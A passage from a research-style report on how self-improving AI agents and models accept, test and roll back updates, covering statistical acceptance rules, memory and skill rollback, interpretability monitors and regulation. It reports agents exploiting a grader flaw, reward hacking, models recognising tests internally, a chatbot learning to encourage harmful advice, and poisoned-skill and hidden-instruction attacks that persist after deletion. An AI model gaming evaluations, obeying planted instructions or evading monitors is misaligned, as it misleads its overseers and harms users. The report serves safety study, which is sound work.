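| Equal computing | The re-test didn't give the original agent extra attempts | Missing |
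| Execution records | In a further experiment, half of 12 learned skills and prompts told the agent to write values, but only 2 made it do so consistently | Words and behaviour disagree |
| Safety results | The re-test measured only task performance | Missing |

The grader read spreadsheet formulas without calculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. An agent that wrote "=SUM(A1:A10)" got no credit, while one that calculated the total and entered the number got credit. Telling the original agent to write numbers instead of formulas raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 33.5% to 62.5%. Held-out tasks couldn't expose this problem because the grader made the same mistake on all of them.

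With a repaired grader, the original agent scored 57.7% and the agents with SkillOpt-Lite's skills averaged 64.3%. The 6.6-point gain was consistent across runs, but it may still overstate what the agents learned, because the repaired grader can't calculate some spreadsheet functions, so writing numbers still helps. When Zeng and colleagues used the repaired grader throughout learning, SkillOpt-Lite gained 5.8 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and nothing with GPT-5.6 Luna.

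The shortcut also creates a risk that the benchmark can't measure. A typed number doesn't change when the user changes the figures it came from, so a budget or dosage table could keep showing an old result. A developer who believed the gain was 36 points might accept that risk. Before keeping the skill for a much smaller gain, the developer should at least test whether the agent replaces users' existing formulas and whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in a spreadsheet.

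## Statistical rules for accepting or rejecting an update

The simplest acceptance rule, which researchers call greedy, is to test a proposed update and the current version on the same tasks and keep whichever scores higher. SkillOpt-Lite works this way, as do many other systems that rewrite their own prompts, skills or code. The recorded score never falls under this rule, but the system can still get worse because a worse update can score higher by chance.

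### How greedy acceptance accumulates errors

When several candidate updates are tested, the one that scores best is often just the luckiest. Suppose a system writes four updates, none better or worse than the current version, and tests each on 100 tasks. If each update changes the outcome on 20 tasks, its measured gain has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The best of the four will then appear about 4.6 points better than the current version on average, if their errors are independent.

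Repeated testing makes such mistakes more likely. A test that passes a useless update 5% of the time has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 such updates (1 − 0.95²⁰). Greedy acceptance passes a useless update nearly half the time.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard corrections for multiple testing handle these two problems but not adaptive reuse, in which earlier results on the tests shape later candidates. Suppose a customer-service agent learns that it failed a test question about a refund for a cancelled concert. It can add a rule about cancelled concerts that fixes that question but helps almost no other customers. An agent that sees only its total score can do something similar more slowly, by trying random changes and combining the ones that happened to raise the score.

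*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the combined effect. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions over 20 rounds and kept whichever version scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the model's accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, a popular prompt optimiser, had the same problem. With 16 questions, its own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on one task when the real gain was 19.2.

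### PACE and anytime-valid tests

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces greedy acceptance with a betting rule. The system runs the current version and the candidate on the same tasks and ignores every task on which both succeed or both fail, as in the sign test. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on the candidate winning each remaining task. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The system accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

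Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. A candidate with one loss needs ten wins.

If the candidate is no better than the current version, every bet is fair at best, so the expected stake never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 5% (1 in 20) chance of ever reaching 20.

PACE's limit holds no matter how often the tester looks at the results or when the tester stops. Statisticians call such a test "anytime-valid". By contrast, someone who checks an ordinary 5% significance test at ten points during data collection, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. An anytime-valid test lets a system stop as soon as the evidence is strong, which saved about 18% of the evaluations in one of ZayxShawn's experiments.

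In that experiment, small Qwen2.5 models solved school maths problems while a separate language model proposed changes to their instructions. The system tested each change on 40 problems. ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large gain. Greedy acceptance accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on 120 separate problems. PACE accepted one real improvement per run and nothing else. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. A conventional paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring any statistical evidence of improvement.

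PACE's 5% limit on false acceptances applies to each candidate separately, so 200 useless candidates could produce up to ten false acceptances on average. ZayxShawn's proof also doesn't account for how earlier results on the same tests influence later candidates.

PACE can also miss modest improvements because its bets are large. If a candidate truly wins 60% of the tasks on which the versions differ, its stake still tends to shrink over time, since 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5 is about −0.03. PACE would reject such a candidate more than half the time, however many tasks it used.

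### An error budget for the whole run

REUSE, the method proposed by Sun and colleagues, offers a stronger guarantee. If the developer sets the error level α to 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every update the system accepts over the whole run is a real improvement in average performance.

The method depends on restricting what the proposer, the component that writes the updates, can learn from the tests. The proposer can use separate development data freely, but all it learns from the tests is whether the system accepted a candidate. It is not shown scores or failed tests.

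This restriction makes it possible to count the ways earlier test results can influence a later candidate. Suppose the proposer writes one candidate per round. Before round 3, there are only four possible histories: the system accepted both earlier candidates, only the first, only the second, or neither. Once the proposer's development data and random choices are fixed, each history leads to one particular candidate for round 3. The tests can affect that candidate only by determining which history happens, so a rule that controls errors for all four possible candidates also controls them for the one the proposer actually writes.

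In general, if the system has accepted p updates before round t and considers K candidates per round, there are C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories. Here C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. REUSE gives each candidate in round t this share of the error budget:

δ(t, p) = α ÷ [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

The factors t(t+1) and (p+1)(p+2) spread the budget over rounds and acceptances. Their reciprocals, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, never add up to more than 1, so the developer doesn't need to decide in advance how long the run will last. The shares for all possible candidates add up to at most α. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is also at most α.

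With α = 0.05 and one candidate per round, the share in round 1 is

0.05 ÷ (2 × 2 × 1) = 0.0125

In round 10, after two acceptances, there are 36 ways to place those acceptances among the nine earlier rounds. The share is

0.05 ÷ (110 × 12 × 36) ≈ 0.00000105

or about one in a million. REUSE spends half of each share on a sign test and half on a lower limit for the size of the gain.

As the shares shrink, the system needs stronger evidence. The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

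√[2 × d × ln(2/δ) ÷ n]

where n is the number of tests and d is the share of tests on which the two versions have different outcomes. With 2,000 tests and 10% disagreement, this is about 2.3 points in round 1 and 3.8 points in round 10 after two acceptances. A gain of 3.8 points means that the candidate wins 138 of the 200 tests on which the versions disagree. The share of the budget has become about 12,000 times smaller, but the detectable gain is less than twice as large because it depends on the logarithm of the share.

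Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts the type of forest growing on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to the program. They ran the experiment with 30 random seeds for each of two test-set sizes and used 50,000 held-out examples to identify false acceptances. The table gives the final gain in true accuracy and the number of false acceptances in 30 runs.

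| Acceptance rule | Gain in points, 2,000 tests | False acceptances | Gain in points, 10,000 tests | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best candidate in each round | 7.04 | 75 of about 390 | 7.19 | 71 of about 426 |
| Greedy search that keeps a pool of good versions | 6.72 | 89 of about 429 | 6.85 | 59 of about 411 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate, similar to PACE | 6.45 | 4 of about 192 | 7.23 | 3 of about 243 |
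| Error budget split evenly over all candidates | 2.35 | 0 of about 39 | 6.90 | 0 of about 195 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 of about 96 | 7.19 | 0 of about 177 |

Under a greedy rule, up to 20.7% of accepted updates were false acceptances, compared with 0% under REUSE. But the greedy rule reached nearly identical final accuracy, so its false acceptances did little lasting damage here. The statistical rules also differed little from one another with 10,000 tests. REUSE made no false acceptances in 60 runs, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5% per run, the rate that the theory allows.

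Sun and colleagues studied classification accuracy and leave safety to future work. Their restriction on feedback would also be awkward for a safety team, because staff usually read the replies that failed a safety test and then fix the problem, which breaks the condition the proof depends on. The team would need one set of cases to learn from and another for which they see only whether an update passed.

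### Limiting the harm an update may do

An update that provably raises the average score can still make one kind of failure more common, even as total failures fall. Several other rules therefore limit losses.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) present a method called TRUST. The developer chooses a tolerance ε, and an update is unacceptable if it lowers the true average score by ε or more. The developer also chooses a limit q, and TRUST keeps the expected share of unacceptable updates among accepted ones to at most q. Like PACE, TRUST gathers evidence by betting, but it accepts an update once there is enough evidence that any loss is smaller than ε, as in a non-inferiority test.

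Because the limit applies to a share, each acceptance leaves more room for error later. With q = 30% and 30 rounds, the default error allowance in the first round is 1%, so the stake has to reach 100. If TRUST accepts the first update, the allowance in round 2 rises to 2% and the stake only has to reach 50. A language model can adjust these allowances based on how promising an update looks, and the guarantee holds even if its assessments are inaccurate.

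Gao and colleagues used q = 30% and ε = 10 points in experiments on question answering and programming. The average gain was 24.8 points with TRUST, 23.6 with greedy acceptance and 22.4 with PACE. Updates that brought no improvement made up 2.8% of acceptances under TRUST and 45.6% under greedy acceptance. The guarantee is much weaker than these results. An update that lowers the score by 9 points never counts as unacceptable, so five such updates could lower it by 45 points without violating the guarantee.

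TRUST looks only at the average, so it can't tell which tasks an update breaks. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare the two versions task by task. SAGE accepts an update only if all of these are true:

- the number of tasks it fixes is greater than λ times the number it breaks, where λ is at least 1;
- a sign test, adjusted for λ, finds that its lead is unlikely to be due to chance;
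- it breaks no more than a set share of the tasks that the current version solves.

Suppose the current version solves 100 of 200 tasks, and an update fixes 15 others but breaks 8 of those 100. Greedy acceptance keeps the update because the total rises by 7. SAGE with a 5% cap rejects it because it breaks 8% of the previously solved tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Under the greedy rule, accepted updates broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the system could already solve. SAGE reduced this rate in 19 combinations, to zero in 13 of them, and raised final scores by an average of 8.7 points. Wang and colleagues report the scores without margins of error. The cap gives every task equal importance, so a developer who cares more about refusals than about spreadsheet formulas would need a separate cap for refusals.

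SAGE compares each update only with the version before it, so small losses can add up. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) addresses this by checking every task category against an anchor that never decreases. The anchor is either the category's score at the start of the run or the best score it has reached. TAME accepts an update if the average rises by a set margin and no category is more than a tolerance η below its anchor.

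Hamm and Zhang prove that if every score estimate is within e of the true score, no category ever falls more than η + 2e below its anchor, which is its starting or best level. The e counts twice because the estimates for the anchor and the new version can each be wrong by e. The bound stays the same however many updates the system accepts.

A tight guarantee requires many tests. With six categories, 50 decisions, 100 fresh tests per category at each decision and a 5% overall chance of error, e is about 23 points. A tolerance of 5 points then guarantees only that no category falls by more than about 51 points. With 20,000 tests per category instead of 100, the limit is about 8 points.

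TAME did much better than this worst case in an experiment in which Qwen3-4B rewrote a prompt for six kinds of maths task. Without a category check, at least one category fell by more than 20 points at some stage in 13 of 30 runs. In one of these runs, the average rose from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. All 13 runs had recovered from these losses by the end, so a final test would have missed them. With the starting or best score as the anchor, no such loss occurred in 30 runs. The average gain was 37 points with the starting score as the anchor, 34 with the best score, and 44 under greedy acceptance.

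Checking each category against the previous version also prevented large losses in these runs, which accepted only about four updates each. In longer simulations, where improving one category often harmed another, this check let a category fall by more than 20 points in 20% to 58% of runs. Such drops occurred in under 1% of runs when the check used a fixed starting score or the best score instead.

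TAME can't protect behaviour that the tests don't measure. Suppose an agent has an instruction never to print passwords and also a filter that removes them. An update that deletes the instruction removes a safeguard, but it changes no test result as long as the filter works, so TAME has no basis for rejecting it.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a check for forgetting. The model stays frozen, and the agent learns which of several short strategy instructions to use. The check limits how far an update can change the agent's preferences among these instructions. It draws on published theorems that bound how much performance a learner loses on earlier tasks. Those theorems assume that the tasks don't depend on the learner, but an agent in use influences the data it later learns from. Sengupta tested the agent's mechanisms together on 52 programming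 tasks, with one run per condition. The number solved rose from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, but these results provide little evidence about whether the forgetting check works.

These are the exact guarantees and the main points that their authors leave unproved:

| Rule | Guarantee | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | At most a 5% chance of accepting any one candidate that is no better | Error control over a whole run, or when test results shape later candidates |
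| REUSE | At least a 95% chance that every accepted update raises the true average | Control of safety and other secondary measures, or a proposer that sees scores |
| TRUST | At most an expected share q of accepted updates lower the average by ε or more | How to choose the correction for reused tests, on which the proof depends |
| SAGE | A limit on the chance of accepting one fixed candidate whose fixes don't outweigh its breakages | Error control over a whole run |
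| TAME | With high probability, no category falls more than η + 2e below its anchor | Protection for unmeasured behaviour, or when a judge's bias is unknown |
| Sengupta's forgetting check | None for an agent that shapes its own data | Whether the published limits on forgetting still hold for such an agent |

### Provable limits on weight updates

Acceptance rules judge an update after somebody has produced it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead calculate in advance which changes to a model's weights are acceptable. They look for a region T around the current weights such that

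for every set of weights θ in T, the average of φ(θ, x, y) ≤ δ

Here φ is a penalty for the model's output on input x when the right answer is y, and δ is the highest average penalty the developer will accept. In the paper's experiments, the average penalty is the error rate on an earlier task.

If training moves the weights out of the certified region, the method moves them back inside it. For example, if the certified range for one weight is 0.7 to 1.0 and training proposes 1.2, the method sets the weight to 1.0. After several tasks, the weights have to stay where all the tasks' regions overlap.

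This approach suits training on user feedback because the requirement holds everywhere in the region, regardless of which data produced the update, whether somebody tampered with the data, or how many updates the developer tried. The developer also doesn't have to predict what users will reward.

A useful region is hard to find. A region that contains only the current weights is safe but allows no learning. Finding the largest safe region is computationally intractable, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use simple shapes such as boxes, which exclude some safe updates. They also estimate the average penalty from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

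The method matched or outperformed existing ways of preventing forgetting on tasks with clear right answers, such as recognising handwritten digits, classifying hate speech and adapting a model to new languages. To certify a chatbot's refusals, however, a developer would need a mathematical function that correctly scores free-form replies, and would have to bound that function over a region of billions of weights.

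### Do strict rules block useful updates?

Some strict rules accept almost no updates. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with statistical evidence and, like REUSE, limit the risk of error over a whole run. They acknowledge a trade-off between wrong acceptances, missed improvements and the resources needed for testing. When Gao and colleagues tried two versions of this method with 200 validation examples, one accepted no updates in 30 runs and the other accepted three.

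Hu and Tang provide the most careful evidence that stricter rules may not raise final scores, because they fixed their hypotheses before the experiment. With 16 test questions, a rule that used earlier data to set its threshold finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average. A rule that chose a candidate on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither rule beat greedy acceptance. A conventional 5% significance test missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement on one task.

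Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the same tests can make greedy acceptance stricter than it appears. Suppose the system accepted a version with a true accuracy of 70% because it scored 80% by luck. The next candidate has to beat 80% on the same questions. Unless the same luck raises its score too, it needs a large real improvement, so the system accepts fewer later updates. This may explain why greedy acceptance didn't cause the steady decline that ZayxShawn had observed. On the task where Hu and Tang expected a decline, the system finished only 0.6 points below its starting score, a difference well within the range of chance.

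Zeng and colleagues, whose study the previous section drew on for its re-tests, point to noisy evaluation as the bottleneck. They generated 100 skills for a command-line agent and ran each one 16 times on ten new tasks. Choosing the best skill for each task raised the success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. Most of that increase would have appeared even if all the skills were equally good, but about 3 points reflected real differences, so the proposer had produced some helpful skills.

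On one set of skills, the usual ways of selecting the better of two did no better than chance. Comparing one run of each skill picked the better one 49.7% of the time, and language-model judges picked it 45% to 49% of the time. When tests are this noisy, a lenient rule accepts most updates and a strict rule rejects most, whether they are good or bad.

Hu and Tang's results partly support this explanation. Increasing the test set from 16 to 256 questions raised the real gain by 6 to 11 points on one task. It made no clear difference in maths, where no rule gained more than 3.1 points. More testing helps only if the proposer has produced improvements that the tests can detect.

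Whether a strict rule is worthwhile also depends on the damage that bad updates do. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, express this as a simple condition. Accepting updates improves a system on average if

π × a × G > (1 − π) × b × L

where π is the share of proposals that help, G is their average gain, L is the average loss from the others, and a and b are the shares of helpful and harmful proposals that the rule accepts.

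Suppose 20% of proposed updates raise the score by 2 points and the rest lower it by 3. A lenient rule that accepts 80% of the helpful updates and 40% of the harmful ones changes the score by an average of 0.32 − 0.96 = −0.64 points per proposal. A strict rule that accepts 30% of the helpful updates and 2% of the harmful ones changes it by 0.12 − 0.05 = +0.07 points. In safety, the loss from a harmful update can be far larger than the gain from a helpful one, which favours strict rules even if they block many useful updates. But the experiments on these acceptance rules measured skill, not refusals, honesty or privacy, so they don't show how much harm a strict rule would prevent.

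A developer who keeps greedy acceptance can still measure its results properly by scoring the original and current versions on held-out questions, as Hu and Tang recommend. With 64 questions, the reported gain was no longer too high on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is accurate enough to expose a large false gain but not a small safety regression.

### When users and their requests change

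REUSE, TRUST and TAME all assume that the tests come from the same distribution of tasks that the system will face later, but users' requests change over time. Suppose an update improves coding answers by 3 points and worsens health answers by 5. If 80% of requests are about coding and 20% are about health, the average rises by 1.4 points (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5). If the split later becomes even, the same update lowers the average by 1 point. A certificate based on the earlier requests would still be correct for those requests, but it would no longer apply to how people use the product.

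TAME's limits on separate categories still apply when the mix of categories changes. If no category has fallen by more than 8 points, no mixture of those categories can have fallen by more than that. A guarantee on the average alone doesn't ensure this. But the category limits don't cover new kinds of request, or changes within a category, such as health questions that shift from diets to drug doses.

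Cheng and colleagues' experiments show how an update that passes its tests can worsen performance on later tasks. A coding agent repaired programs with several kinds of fault and wrote itself short pieces of advice. Before accepting new advice, the agent tested it on the current kind of fault and those it had already met, but it couldn't test kinds that hadn't appeared yet. An agent that never learned had an average score of 0.775. The learning agent averaged 0.713 when it used accepted advice for every task, and 0.816 when it used the same advice only for the kind of fault that had produced it.

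In 27 further trials with the faults in random order, restricting the advice in this way raised the score by 0.063 compared with using it everywhere. Restricting where an update applies can therefore reduce the harm it does on untested requests. This is easier for a stored skill than for a change to the weights, which can affect every reply. It also requires the agent to identify the type of each request.

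An update can also change what users ask. A chatbot that becomes more flattering may attract longer and more personal conversations, in which flattery does more harm, and tests from before the update would contain too few of these conversations. Sengupta draws on a branch of statistics called performative prediction, which studies models that change the data later used to judge them. Work in that field shows that repeated updating can stabilize if each update changes the data only slightly and the learning problem is mathematically well behaved. Developers can't assume that users will react so mildly, but they can measure the reaction with an A/B test that compares the two groups' requests as well as the system's replies.

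## When to test again and what to undo: proposals, practice and law

An update can pass every test and still prove harmful, because users later make requests that the tests didn't cover. The developer then needs a rule for when to test again and a way to undo the update. Both are harder for a system that learns from its users, because it may have no clear boundary between versions and a single bad lesson can spread to several places.

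### Four proposals for systems that keep changing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists four possible safeguards for models that learn in use: limits on drift, update logs, separation of stable parts from parts that learn, and continuous certification. It considers none of them fully developed.

A drift limit would require a model to be evaluated again if it moved more than a set distance from the version that passed. The developer could compare the two sets of weights, but a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Chen and colleagues instead propose comparing the current system's decisions on a fixed set of safety probes with those of the original system. Like the drift statistic of Abbas and colleagues, this measure counts improvements and regressions alike. There is also no established theory for setting the limit, so a developer who allowed 5% of decisions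 to change would be guessing how much drift is dangerous.

An update log records what the system learned, so that investigators can trace a fault to its source. Chen and colleagues would include both accepted and rejected updates, and the version of the judge that scored them, since a score can rise because the judge has started scoring more leniently. In memory systems, each item can also keep a record of its source. One experiment in their survey labelled memories by whether their source had the authority to direct an action. The labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0% over 350 pairs of cases, with almost no effect on authorised tasks.

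Logs are less informative about weights, because a developer can record which conversations went into a training batch without knowing which of them changed the model's behaviour. The logs may also contain private conversations, and keeping these for investigators conflicts with deleting them when users ask.

Separation would keep safety behaviour in fixed parts of the system and confine learning to other parts. Today's language models hold both in the same weights. An agent with frozen weights and a growing memory already has this separation, yet such agents became less safe in the memory experiments. The fixed part therefore has to control what the agent does, for instance by checking each action against permissions that the agent can't edit. CaMeL, a design that Chen and colleagues describe, works out the permitted steps from the user's trusted request, so text the agent reads later can't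 authorise new ones.

Under continuous certification, a regulator would monitor the system's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Auditors would need lasting access to the training data, the update process and the current weights. Cursor's fastest pace would produce about 1,750 versions a year, so certifying the update procedure seems more practical than certifying each version. The Oxford post also suggests that evaluation reports state how long their findings are likely to remain valid. Developers could do that now, although any expiry date would again be a guess.

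### Undoing what a system has learned

Restoring old weights is the simplest repair, if the developer has kept a copy. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day. This removes everything the model has learned since the copy was saved, including useful improvements. If the feedback that caused the fault stays in the training data, the next update may reintroduce the fault.

Removing one learned behaviour and keeping the rest is much harder. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods for this, but Chen and colleagues warn that they may hide a behaviour that returns when someone rewords the request or trains the model further.

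Deleting a memory is easy if the system hasn't made anything from it. Suppose an agent reads a fraudulent email and notes that a supplier has new bank details. It later includes the account number in a summary of the supplier, saves a payment skill that fills in that number automatically, and shares the skill with a colleague's agent. Deleting the email and the note would leave the summary and both copies of the skill in place.

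Two attack studies in the survey by Chen and colleagues show that an attack's effects can remain after its source is deleted. In SkillJack, 80% of the attacks that worked through a saved skill still worked after the researchers deleted the poisoned records behind it. In EVOMAL, coding agents read eight planted malicious skills and copied the malicious pattern into 31 to 64 new skills of their own, depending on the model, and all of these would have remained if the original eight had been deleted.

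Chen and colleagues' recommendations for recovery amount to this procedure:

1. Isolate the suspect item and trace what came from it before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence.
2. List everything derived from it, including summaries, search indexes, skills, permissions and copies held by other agents.
3. Correct, restrict or delete each item on the list.
4. Repeat the case that failed, to check whether the behaviour is gone.
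5. Let the system resume learning for a fixed number of updates, then repeat the safety probes.

The last step matters because the system may relearn the same lesson from a record the developer missed. A developer can claim only to have repaired the items it found, and should report which stores it couldn't inspect. A rollback also can't recall an email or a payment the agent has already sent.

Chen and colleagues found little research on the later steps, including repairing derived items and testing after learning resumes. Most of the work in their pool of 683 papers concerns what enters memory, what the agent retrieves, and how to block a harmful action as it happens. They also compared 12 groups of benchmarks and defences in detail. None fully tested rollback or verified deletion, and only three partly tested either. They chose these groups as examples, so the count doesn't estimate how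 common such tests are.

SafeEvolve, one of the better-tested repair methods, narrows or retires saved skills that prove unsafe. It reduced the attack success rate in later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. Success on useful tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%, so the repair removed some useful lessons too.

### A worked case: Enmo Safety

*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Intel that keeps everything it learns in two text files, which makes exact rollback possible. The system is a harness around a model whose weights stay fixed. It uses keyword rules to look for dangerous requests, a safety prompt to guide the model, and a filter to block some replies. It also marks outside documents as data that the model shouldn't obey, a technique called spotlighting.

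The harness learns in rounds. A second language model reads up to eight failures and proposes one change to the rules or the prompt. A program rejects changes that are too long or contain phrases such as "always comply". For the remaining changes, an acceptance rule compares the old and new versions on separate test cases. Unsafe replies must not increase, refusals of harmless requests may rise only slightly, and at least one of the two has to fall. The system saves every version and logs every decision with its reasons and scores. If it rejects a change, it restores the previous files byte for byte.

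In the first run, the program blocked five of eleven proposals before testing, and the acceptance rule rejected four more. The two accepted proposals were both instructions to refuse less. Khan and colleagues then tested the harness on 150 new requests. The harness had learned only from Claude Haiku 4.5, so its results with GPT-5.3-Codex show how well what it learned transferred to another model.

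| Outcome | Claude Haiku 4.5: no harness → evolved harness | GPT-5.3-Codex: no harness → evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed instructions hidden in a document | 8.0% → 0.0% | 24.0% → 16.0% |
| Complied with a harmful request | 0.0% → 2.7% | 1.3% → 10.7% |
| All unsafe replies to attacks | 1.8% → 1.8% | 8.0% → 13.3% |
| Refused a harmless request | 25.2% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. On GPT-5.3-Codex, results got worse on ten requests and better on four (p = 0.18). A plausible explanation is that instructions that corrected Haiku's over-refusal allowed GPT-5.3-Codex, which had no such problem, to do more harm. Khan and colleagues then changed the acceptance rule to require updates to pass on both models.

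They also found that their judge had counted some summaries as obeying a hidden instruction when they only mentioned it. The figures for GPT-5.3-Codex in the first row are therefore probably too high.

A later version of the harness, tested on six models, reduced unsafe replies from 12.9% to 7.1% on MAI Code 1.1 Flash and from 10.2% to 3.6% on Gemma 4 31B. The other four models showed no significant change, and these two reductions were the only significant results among 18 comparisons. If the harness had no effect and the comparisons were independent, two or more would reach significance about 23% of the time. But these two models were also the least safe without the harness, so they were the most likely to benefit.

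The same version had a fault that ordinary tests would miss. When the keyword rules found nothing suspicious, the harness sent the model a message that no sign of harm had been detected and that it should complete the task. Khan and colleagues disguised harmful requests by replacing letters with digits, and the rules didn't recognise them. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 0% of harmful tool tasks without the harness and 16% with it, while MAI Code's share rose from 12% to 28%. Rewording the message reduced these rates to 0% and 8%, but made all four models tested refuse more harmless tool tasks.

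Khan and colleagues adopted the reworded version after a human review, without applying their own acceptance rule to it. They can restore the previous version of the harness exactly with one command, but it may not behave as it did before if the company that supplies the underlying model has changed that model since.

### Checking mechanisms as well as behaviour

Developers can restore an earlier version or repair a memory only if they notice that something is wrong, and behavioural tests cover only a tiny share of possible requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking the model's internal mechanisms too. Interpretability researchers study how a network's internal activity produces its replies. If they could identify, say, the 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, a developer could check whether those features survived each update. This check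 might take little enough computation to run on every batch of training, and it might reveal a weakening safeguard before the model's replies changed.

This would require methods that track a mechanism as the model changes, but existing methods mostly describe a fixed model. Even with better tools, the features could survive while the model learned during training to bypass them. And if an agent becomes less safe through its memory, inspecting its weights won't reveal the problem. The check would have to examine the model's internal activity while it uses that memory.

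Leading research teams have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems in 2025. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months.

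Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So a tester who reads only replies and written reasoning may miss more with each new model. According to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

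*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One model turns a snapshot of internal activity into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which Claude's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Such information would help a regression tester judge whether a good score reflects safer behaviour or better recognition of tests. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

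Detectors for a single behaviour are simpler. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and can be detected in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A detector built for one version may stop working after the weights change, so a developer would need to check it against known examples after each update. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops. For now, internal checks can supplement a regression suite but can't replace it.

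### What triggers a new evaluation at the leading laboratories

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out when they test for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level not covered by existing safeguards. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

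Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 around risk reports every three to six months.

A small update based on user feedback would rarely trigger any of these on its own. Testing on a fixed schedule eventually covers the combined effect of many small updates, but at Cursor's pace hundreds of versions could reach users before the next test. The frameworks also cover a narrow set of dangers. The GPT-4o update didn't make ChatGPT better at designing weapons, so a framework of this kind would have given OpenAI no reason to stop it. Protection against such regressions depends on each company's ordinary launch tests.

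California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A long series of small updates may never include one that is clearly substantial.

### Planned changes to medical software

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer ordinarily needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, however, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

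The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and how updates reach users;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the changes might affect one another.

For example, when hospitals buy new scanners, a plan might let a company retrain its software that detects bleeding in brain scans. The protocol could require the new version to match the old one's sensitivity on held-out test images. If it fails, the company can't release the update under the plan. The guidance also allows automatic updates and versions that differ between hospitals, if the plan describes them.

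In effect, the plan is a regression test and an acceptance rule that a regulator has approved in advance. It suits software with a narrow purpose and a measurable right answer. It suits a chatbot that learns from conversations much less well, because the developer can't list in advance what users will teach it. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, a therapy chatbot learned to encourage the 2% of users who rewarded bad advice, a change no developer would have included in a plan. A plan for such a product would have to specify what must not change, which requires good tests of every important safety property.

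### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

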